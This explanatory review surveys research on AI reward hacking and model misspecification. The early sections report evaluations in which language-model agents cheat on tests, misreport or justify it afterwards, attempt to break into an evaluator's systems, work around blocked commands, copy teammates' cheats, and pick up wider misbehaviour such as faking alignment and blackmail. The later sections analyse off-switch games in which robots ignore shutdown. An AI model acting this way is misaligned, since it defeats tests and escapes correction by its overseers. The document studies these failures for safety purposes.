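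Pan and colleagues' finding about capability hasn't held consistently for language models. Rogero cites three comparisons. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other. In the third, more capable models cheated less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found no clear trend on tests of hacking ability, although every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. These results don't contradict the traffic experiment, because Pan and colleagues changed an agent's capability while keeping its reward the same, whereas commercial models also differ in their rewards and safety training.

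AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action had been allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether something would be cheating and then did it anyway. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems.

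AISI would have to run the same tasks with the rules stated more plainly to tell whether the agents misunderstood the rules or disregarded them. Højmark and colleagues' test on o3 comes closer to isolating a cause because it changed only what the model believed about the grader and the developer. A model late in training mostly did what it thought the grader rewarded, which suggests that the reward used in training caused the behavior.

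Fixing the reward is the obvious response, and Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. But such fixes seldom stop it completely. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some of the commands that gave agents access to the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

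In November 2025, Anthropic reported that training models on programming tasks with known loopholes could lead to misbehaviour well beyond those tasks. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also started to fake agreement with their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and cooperate with people who had malicious goals. According to Rogero's summary, ordinary safety training removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

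In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and compared several ways of preventing it. They used 103 programming problems with faulty tests that no honest solution could pass, and told the model about the loopholes. Models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. To measure wider misbehaviour, they averaged ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, one from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and one from a scenario in which it could gain influence by framing a colleague.

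The models' wider misbehaviour rose as they started to cheat. It did not rise in runs where they never learned to cheat, or when Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes and trained on the repaired problems. Training on the repaired problems directly tested the effect of correcting the reward, and the result links the misbehaviour to cheating rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

Rewording the instructions worked almost as well. This method, called inoculation prompting, uses a training prompt that tells the model cheating is acceptable for this task. Anthropic's study had also found it effective. The model cheats just as much and earns the same rewards, but afterwards Jose and Stastny's models scored about the same as ones that had never learned to cheat. The reward alone can't explain the wider misbehaviour, since the same reward for the same actions had different effects. What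 the model learns seems to depend on what the actions mean in context, because breaking a rule to get a reward is evidence of a bad character, while following an odd instruction is not.

If that is right, a model that already believes cheating is acceptable should need no special prompt. Jose and Stastny tested this by first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate and approved more of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its combined misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, versus 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others.

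Jose and Stastny suggest that ordinary training text already links cheating with bad behaviour, and that the documents meant to break this link strengthened it. They had more success creating a new link. After training on documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat reasoned more in that way about ethical questions, although learning to cheat without those documents had no such effect. A model can therefore express a belief convincingly even if that belief has little or no effect on what it learns next.

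This comparison is imperfect because the documents made the model misbehave somewhat in the blackmail scenario before any training in cheating, though the difference remained when that scenario was excluded. The experiment covers only one model and one set of tasks. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by other researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Some other open models have learned to cheat often with little or no wider misbehaviour, and nobody yet knows which features of a model or its training cause cheating to lead to wider misbehaviour.

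### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test. Their instructions were not to work around the tests and to report any task that couldn't be done as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its program made the faulty test pass by violating these instructions.

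Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams and could see their teammates' earlier programs, 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

In the teams' first round, 33% of agents cheated even though they had no earlier work to imitate. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

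That sentence was true, so these agents did not need a false belief to cheat. They may have been pursuing acceptance once they knew how to get it, or may have taken the sentence as permission. Vaid prefers the second explanation. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, which fits either explanation. But permission can't fully explain the copying, because agents also copied rejected cheats, which still showed them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

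Vaid also told agents the relevant fact, by adding a note to the accepted cheat admitting that the test was faulty. These are the shares of agents that made the faulty test pass:

| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |

Some agents may have tried to satisfy the test because they thought it was valid, and the note would have corrected that belief. But most agents using Luna kept cheating after they knew the test was faulty, so that belief can't explain their behavior. Even where cheating fell by half, the cause is uncertain, because telling agents that a test is faulty also reminds them that they are supposed to report faulty tests.

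Warnings from honest teammates had a large effect if they came early enough. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next task. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of the other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models themselves had not changed, so the influence came mainly from the earlier conversation.

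The spread of cheating varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also put one cheating agent into each of several networks of 256 agents. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

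In real incidents, it is harder to show that one agent influenced another. Rogero describes how OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking tests passed messages to each other through an internal software system, then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, apparently to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have led honest agents to cheat, or they may only have attracted dishonest ones. Vaid could rule out the second possibility in the team experiments by controlling what each agent saw, which nobody did in the real case.

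## Agents that are uncertain about their objective and wrong about the possibilities

Some of the objectives that designers give AI systems will probably be wrong. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore propose building agents that start out unsure of their objective and learn it from people. Such an agent has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence about what it should be doing. But it can lose that reason if the true objective isn't among the possibilities it considers.

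*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both get the same reward at each step, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Only the person knows $\theta$, which determines what is valuable. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and learns about $\theta$ from what the person does. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Unlike a model trained on human ratings, the robot gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what the person really wants.

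### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case. A robot has a plan worth $U$ to a person, and $U$ may be negative. The robot can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

A rational person who knows $U$ allows the plan if $U$ is positive and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, while the best the robot can do by itself is $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0,

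$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

and waiting never looks worse. It looks strictly better whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 75% chance that the plan is worth 4 and a 25% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because the person would stop the plan if it were bad.

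People make mistakes, which weakens the robot's incentive to wait. If the person in this example makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $3 - 5e$, so the robot waits only if $e$ is below 40%. A robot that is certain of $U$ will decide for itself if there is any chance of a mistake. This is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

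### A robot that has ruled out the truth

Uncertainty about its objective may be necessary for a robot to defer to a person, but it isn't enough. Suppose the robot thinks that $U$, the value of its plan to the person, is equally likely to be 1 or 3, when it is really −10. The robot expects a rational person to approve the plan in either case, so it assigns an expected value of 2 both to waiting for approval and to acting immediately. Even a slight penalty for asking would then be a reason not to ask.

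Allowing for human error makes this robot less cooperative. If it assumes that the person approves a plan with the Boltzmann probability $1/(1+e^{-U})$, it expects the person to press the switch by mistake 27% of the time when $U$ is 1 and 5% when $U$ is 3. Waiting is then worth only 1.79, so the robot acts without waiting.

If the person presses the switch first, and the robot can ignore it, the robot becomes 85% sure that $U$ is 1. The plan still seems worth 1.3, so the robot wants to continue. More presses push its estimate of $U$ towards 1 but never below, just as no number of locked doors could convince the walker that the café had closed for good. The inequality still holds, but its expectations are calculated from the robot's own beliefs.

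### Missing features and a wrong sign

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the person's preferences from them and then does what it thinks best. With a correct model, the ideal robot of this kind does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. But when the robot's model was missing features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

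A car with three possible routes shows why. The routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and cost 1, 2 and 3 dollars, respectively. The passenger orders the car to take the middle one because the other two pass through a dangerous junction. The car scores routes only by a weighted sum of time and cost. Whatever the weights, the middle route never scores higher than both of the others, so no preferences the car can represent would make it the single best choice. The car therefore disobeys unless all three routes tie.

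*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the error is a single wrong sign. A robot can follow a risky plan worth $2 - 52\theta$ or a safe one worth 1, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a programming error that makes it value the risky plan at $2 + 52\theta$. This robot is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it expects at least 2 from the risky plan whichever value $\theta$ has. It therefore ignores both a recommendation to choose the safe plan and a later instruction to shut down.

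In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the result is −50. This lowers the average value of a game by 2.5, and no game can bring the person more than 2, so they would be better off without the robot whatever they do.

If the designers instead force the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can get an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the situations in which the switch works will do so. Designers could try to remove this incentive by giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. Carey shows that this works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit.

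Adam Gleave, discussing *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), replies that any method fails if someone implements it wrongly, though he adds that some methods are more fragile than others. This reply seems weak for an off switch, because people need one mainly when something else has gone wrong. Carey argues that the switch should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, rather than on a flawless prior and reward function.

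*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a related approach that doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences. It ranks safety goals, such as allowing shutdown, above the agent's task. Nayebi proves that violations of these goals grow at most in proportion to the errors in the agent's learned objectives and control, and shrink as the designer sets larger safety margins. The guarantee is useful when these errors are small, which they aren't if a large reward has the wrong sign.

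### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent also loses its uncertainty about its objective as it learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raised it as an objection to the work of Russell's centre at Berkeley.

Suppose an AI thinks people want either A or B, with equal probability. Providing the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue what they want on their own, less efficiently, for a value of 6. Shutting down looks better than guessing, which is worth 5 on average. But the AI could watch people until it knows which they want and then provide it, for a value of nearly 10. It therefore has a reason to resist being shut down now, even while it is uncertain.

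This may be acceptable if people want A or B, since the AI will find out which and provide it. But if they want C, the AI will settle on whichever of A and B fits their behaviour better, and further objections will have little effect. Gleave gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes.

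*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about what people want, and may even ask them about the colour, but it is not uncertain about whether they want the paperclips.

The objection is therefore strongest when the agent's model is misspecified. Once an agent has finished learning, it has little need of an off switch if it is right about its objective, but if it is wrong, it is as hard to correct as an agent with a fixed objective.

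### Disobedience with a correct model

Even a correct model doesn't guarantee deference. Freedman and Gleave show this by relaxing three assumptions of the off-switch game:

- *The game has one round.* In a game of 100 rounds, a robot whose first proposal leads the person to switch it off may stay on to propose something else. Giving the person a "wait" option, separate from "shut down", solves this.
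- *The person makes no mistakes.* A robot that expects mistaken shutdowns may ignore some instructions. Asking the person to judge only short, simple plans makes mistakes less likely.
- *Feedback is free.* Asking for approval before picking up every mug would make a household robot useless, so it will sometimes act without asking.

Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that these robots usually fail by pausing or acting cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the person has just rejected. But this depends on the robot treating the rejection as evidence that the plan might be bad. The robot that thinks $U$ is 1 or 3 can't do that, so it would carry on with the rejected plan.

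Differences in knowledge can also make it best for an AI not to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI that has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

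| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can't tell whether its code is old or new. Their best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because the person then knows that any code they are asked about is new.

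Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, but that when the person knows only some of it, giving them more information can make the AI defer less. Letting the AI send the person a limited message can have the same effect.

The AI in this example disobeys for the person's benefit, but only because its values for the four outcomes are right. Suppose that old code damages version 2.0, causing a loss of 20 instead of 1, and only the person knows this. Running old code without asking then gives an average of −3. If the AI always asked, the person would refuse on both versions, and the value would be 0. Someone who sees only that the AI didn't ask can't tell whether it knew more than they did or was mistaken.

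### Giving the agent more possibilities

The most direct remedy is to give the robot a wider range of possible objectives. Even a small probability on the true objective can be enough to change what the robot does. The robot that thinks $U$ is 1 or 3 would wait for approval if it also gave −10 a probability of just over 2%, even if its assumptions about human error stayed the same.

Milli and colleagues also found that including too many features is much safer than including too few. Adding irrelevant features made their robot more obedient than it was with the correct model, and it still eventually learned to do as well as possible. If the car's model included danger as well as time and cost, it could account for the order to take the middle route.

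But considering a wider range of possibilities has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful to the person, and that this loss grows with the number of actions available to it. Carey points out that reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which can also leave out the truth.

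There may also be no true objective. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some values can't be measured on one scale, the utility function that assistance games try to learn doesn't exist, so no list of possible objectives could contain it.

### Noticing that nothing fits

An agent could instead check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person does. Without this check, a robot can misread even a plain correction. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm to keep it further from her. The robot's model doesn't include its distance from her, but the push also changes its distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

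In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot estimate how closely a person's behaviour followed each candidate objective, instead of assuming a fixed amount of noise. If the behaviour looks almost random under every candidate, the robot treats its candidates as a poor explanation and learns less from the behaviour. The researchers tested this on a robot arm with demonstrations and physical corrections.

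Milli and colleagues tried a different test. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it can find preferences that would make each order the best choice. A robot with the right features nearly always can, so frequent failures suggest that some features are missing. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

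When the robot can't explain a person's behavior, one method gives the person's input less weight, while the other follows the person's orders. This difference is crucial for an off switch. Suppose someone presses the switch ten times in a row, and the robot believes that $U$ is either 1 or 3. Even if $U$ were 1, the chance of ten mistaken presses would be about two in a million, so something in the robot's model is clearly wrong. If the robot concludes that its list of possible values is wrong, it should stop. If it concludes that the person presses switches at random, it should ignore the presses. The presses fit both explanations, so designers have to decide in advance which one the robot should act on.

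Neither test catches every error. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with many hypotheses can often explain an input fairly well with a wrong one, and mistake the unexplained part for noise. It would need much more input, and more variety in it, before every hypothesis failed. Adding hypotheses can therefore make it harder for the robot to notice that the right one is still missing.

Carey describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test would not detect. A robot treats two different actions as the same one and always performs the worse version. It passes the test because, in its model, the person always orders the same thing, so it predicts every order correctly. If the better version were "shut down", the robot would never shut down.

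### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from what the designer wrote down. They treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the list of weights in the written reward function, $w^*$ the true weights and $\tilde M$ the training environment, they assume that

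$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,]\big).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a course of behaviour $\xi$, and $\pi$ gives the behaviour that the written weights would produce. Designers are therefore more likely to write a reward function that leads to good results in the training environment. The written function is weak evidence about anything that environment doesn't contain.

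For example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. The function subtracts 1 for each step and has no penalty for lava because the designer never thought of it. The robot considers three possible rewards for stepping on lava, −10, 0 and 10, and gives them equal probability. All three lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the robot can't work out from the written function which one is right.

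On a new map, the robot can take two steps, one of them on lava, or walk six steps around it. The average reward for lava is 0 across the reward functions the robot considers plausible. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore takes the short route, which scores −2 instead of −6, just as it would if it were certain that the reward for lava was 0. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions. The short route then scores −12, so the robot walks around the lava.

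In simulations, robots of this kind reliably avoided lava when they had a sensor for each type of terrain. With only 50 raw measurements and no lava sensor, they still did better than robots that took the written reward literally. This improvement was harder to achieve when the designer defined the reward using a classifier trained on familiar terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

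The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), notes that the true reward function needn't be one the designer could have written, but the robot still needs a prior that covers it.

Inverse reward design helps with situations the designer forgot if the robot considers a wide enough range of possibilities. If the robot in the example considered only rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for lava, the short route would score −3 at worst, and the robot would take that route even if lava would destroy it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

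### Assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Only the person can see the design of the house. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its own actions.

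With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. In a separate study, 16 people rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

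Laidlaw and colleagues tested how an assistant performs when its model of people is wrong. They built eight models of human players, trained an assistant with each one and tested it with all the others. In most combinations the assistant still saved the player work. The study with real people was another test, since no model matched them exactly. The choice of model also mattered. A model close to Boltzmann rationality predicted real players' actions far worse than models that had learned from recordings of people playing.

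The experiments didn't test what happens when the assistant can't represent the true objective. The houses in the final tests were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, and the assistant could represent any arrangement of the ten types of block. It couldn't have represented the goal of a person who wanted to build the roof themselves or keep a clear view of a lake.

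Two theoretical papers from 2026 also leave this question open. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for learning to cooperate that guarantee about 63% of the best achievable value in the long run, and shows that no efficient method can guarantee more unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that an assistant can remain unsure even when the true goal is on its list. Suppose that boiling a kettle is the only good first step for making tea, but one of two equally good first steps for making dinner. An assistant that initially thinks the two goals equally likely and sees someone boil a kettle can be only two-thirds sure that the person wants tea, even if the person is perfectly rational. It can resolve this doubt by watching what the person does next. But if the person wants a hot-water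 bottle and the assistant has never considered that possibility, watching may only make it more confident that they want tea.

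## Decision rules for agents whose models may be wrong

A longer list of hypotheses makes misspecification less likely, but no agent in the real world can have a complete list. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent is part of the world it models and therefore smaller than that world. An exact model of the world would have to contain an exact model of the agent, and that model alone would fill the agent's memory.

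A few physical laws and a starting state might describe the world exactly, which would answer the argument about size. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, and the agent couldn't calculate what those laws predict.

Other agents also make the world harder to model. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a mapmaker has to draw the route of an unfinished road, but the builders will look at the map and build something else. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment, has no hypothesis for a world containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is not itself computable (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs agents that give some probability to the truth about equally powerful agents, but these agents need an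 imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device.

Even if none of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is true, its total log-loss will never exceed that of any hypothesis by more than $\ln(1/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the prior probability it gave that hypothesis. For a prior of 1%, this bound is 4.6. The guarantee covers only predictions. The learner who thought that a fair coin landed heads 60% of the time predicted as well as its hypotheses allowed, but lost money on every ticket. Several decision rules are meant to protect the agent's payoffs as well.

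### A worst case with a penalty

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed a rule from control theory in 2001. The agent keeps its model $q$ but imagines an adversary who can replace it with any other distribution $p$, at a price of $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence. The agent values an option with utility $u$ at

$$V = \min_p \big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \big\} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u/\lambda}\big].$$

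The smaller $\lambda$ is, the less the agent trusts its model.

Suppose the agent's model says a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, and $\lambda$ is 5. The adversary does best by cutting the chance of winning to 12%. This lowers the average payoff to 1.19 and adds a penalty of 1.64, so the gamble is worth 2.83 to the agent. The agent therefore prefers a sure 4, although the gamble pays 5 on average under its model.

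The formula also guarantees that the average payoff is at least $V - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, whatever the true distribution $p$ is. If the real chance of winning is 30%, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the guaranteed average is 2.42, while the actual average is 3.

This protects the agent against wrong probabilities but not against events its model leaves out. If $q$ gives an event zero probability, any $p$ that gives it positive probability has infinite divergence from $q$, so the adversary never chooses such a $p$.

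The agent's choices depend heavily on $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above about 12, it would take the gamble. With $\lambda$ at 5, it would choose a sure 4 over an even chance of a million, because an even chance of any prize or nothing is worth at most $5 \ln 2$, or 3.47. A value of $\lambda$ that suits small stakes can therefore be absurd for large ones. An observer could also mistake this agent for one that trusts the model completely and dislikes risk, because, by the formula on the right, the two make exactly the same choices.

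### Which model, or none of them

An agent with several models can doubt which of them is right, and it can also doubt that any of them is. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate the two doubts. Their agent has a set $Q$ of "structured" models, which it takes seriously for scientific or other reasons. It works out the penalised value of an option under each one and uses the lowest:

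$$V = \min_{q \in Q} \; \min_p \big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \big\}.$$

If $\lambda$ is infinite, the agent trusts its set and simply assumes the worst model in it. Here is the value of a gamble that pays 10 or 0:

| Chance of winning, according to the agent's models | Trusts the set | Fears that every model is wrong ($\lambda = 5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 4.65 |
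| 70% or 50% | 5 | 2.83 |

Moving down a column adds doubt about which model is right, and moving across a row adds doubt about whether any of them is. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from axioms about reasonable choice. They also show that the agent still uses its models. If one event is at least as likely as another under every model, the agent will be at least as willing to bet on it. With more complicated options, the agent may prefer one that is worse under every model, as it does when it prefers the sure 4.

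### Concern that depends on the evidence

A fixed $\lambda$ makes an agent equally wary of a model that has predicted perfectly for years and one that has failed every day. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, ties the agent's wariness to its record. After $t$ observations,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_t} = \frac{\mathrm{LLR}_t}{c\,t},$$

where $\mathrm{LLR}_t$ is the log of how much better the best-fitting distribution in a much wider set explains the data than the agent's best model does, and $c$ is a constant. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and averages the penalised values across its models.

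In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out for a payoff of 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's models put the chance at 90% or 40%. A Bayesian settles on 40%, bets on tails and loses 0.2 a round on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the average log-likelihood ratio approaches 0.081, the KL divergence of the 40% model from the truth. This is enough to make the agent stop betting if $c$ is below 0.2. If 60% had been among its models, the ratio would have shrunk to zero, and the agent would have bet on heads and won 0.2 a round on average.

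Lanzani proves that, with a suitable $c$, an agent following the rule comes arbitrarily close to meeting two goals: earning at least what it could have guaranteed itself against every possible outcome, and doing as well as possible if its model is correct or nearly correct. Rules under which concern grows faster or slower than the average ratio fail to meet one of these goals in some problems. The proof requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does, and no single value of $c$ works for every problem.

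This rule can help only if the agent sees data that its model fits poorly. The seller who charges 4 has a model that fits the sales at that price perfectly, so the seller's concern would fall to zero and the price would stay at 4. Lanzani proves that if an agent settles on an action and one of its models is right about that action's results, the action is a self-confirming equilibrium, which need not be the best choice.

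The rule can also make behaviour cycle. Lanzani applies it to a central bank that follows a cautious policy, finds that its models explain the results well and becomes bolder. The models explain the results of the bolder policy badly, so the bank returns to caution. Some evidence on income tax suggests that people behave like an agent following the rule. Lanzani cites a study in which about 40% of people believed in a simplified, linear tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it. An agent following the rule would hold back in the same way after noticing that its tax bills didn't fit its theory.

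### Learning more slowly

Another approach changes how the agent learns and leaves its choices alone. Tempered updating raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(\theta \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} Q_\theta(y_i)^{\eta}.$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent never learns anything. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, ordinary Bayesian learning fitted curves to noise, and a learning rate below 1 corrected the problem.

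Their method, SafeBayes, finds the rate from the data. It predicts each observation from the earlier ones and picks the rate at which the individual hypotheses, rather than a blend of them, predict best. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4. It did far better than ordinary Bayesian learning when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when the model was right. Treating $\eta$ as another unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule didn't work, because the resulting rate was too high.

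Tempering helps an agent reach the best-fitting hypothesis, but it doesn't change which hypothesis that is. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that where tempered and ordinary learning both converge, they converge on the same hypotheses. With a rate of 0.4, the learner with the fair coin would still favour 60% heads by roughly 400 billion to one after 1,000 tosses. The walker would still become convinced that the closed café opens five days in ten.

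Statisticians also use tempering to stop a misspecified model from understating its uncertainty. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), no single learning rate can in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. Statisticians also disagree about how to choose the rate, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes several methods with different goals. One recent proposal picks the rate by checking whether the fitted model could have produced the data, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check gives the same result at every rate in the standard linear model with known noise.

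### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

All the rules so far use hypotheses that assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy dropped this requirement in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify one property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest unspecified. Formally, it is a convex set containing every probability distribution that has the property. The agent assumes the worst distribution in the set.

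Suppose the walker's hypothesis is that the café opens every Monday, with no assumption about other days. In the worst case it is shut on all other days, so the walker goes on Mondays, for a value of 7, and otherwise stays at home. Whether the café opens on those other days may depend on the weather, the owner's moods or the owner's guesses about the walker, but the model doesn't have to include any of this. The hypothesis is true as long as the café opens every Monday, which is a far weaker requirement than having the exact process among the walker's hypotheses.

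The agent usually has many such hypotheses and must learn which are true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure its success against the best guarantee it could have had. If $h^*$ is a true hypothesis and $h^*(a)$ is the set of distributions it allows after action $a$, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T \max_a \min_{P \in h^*(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

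For some broad classes of problem, regret provably grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. If several hypotheses are true, the agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable one predicts, or better. A walker who also considered the hypothesis "open at least nine Tuesdays in ten" and found it true would start going on Tuesdays.

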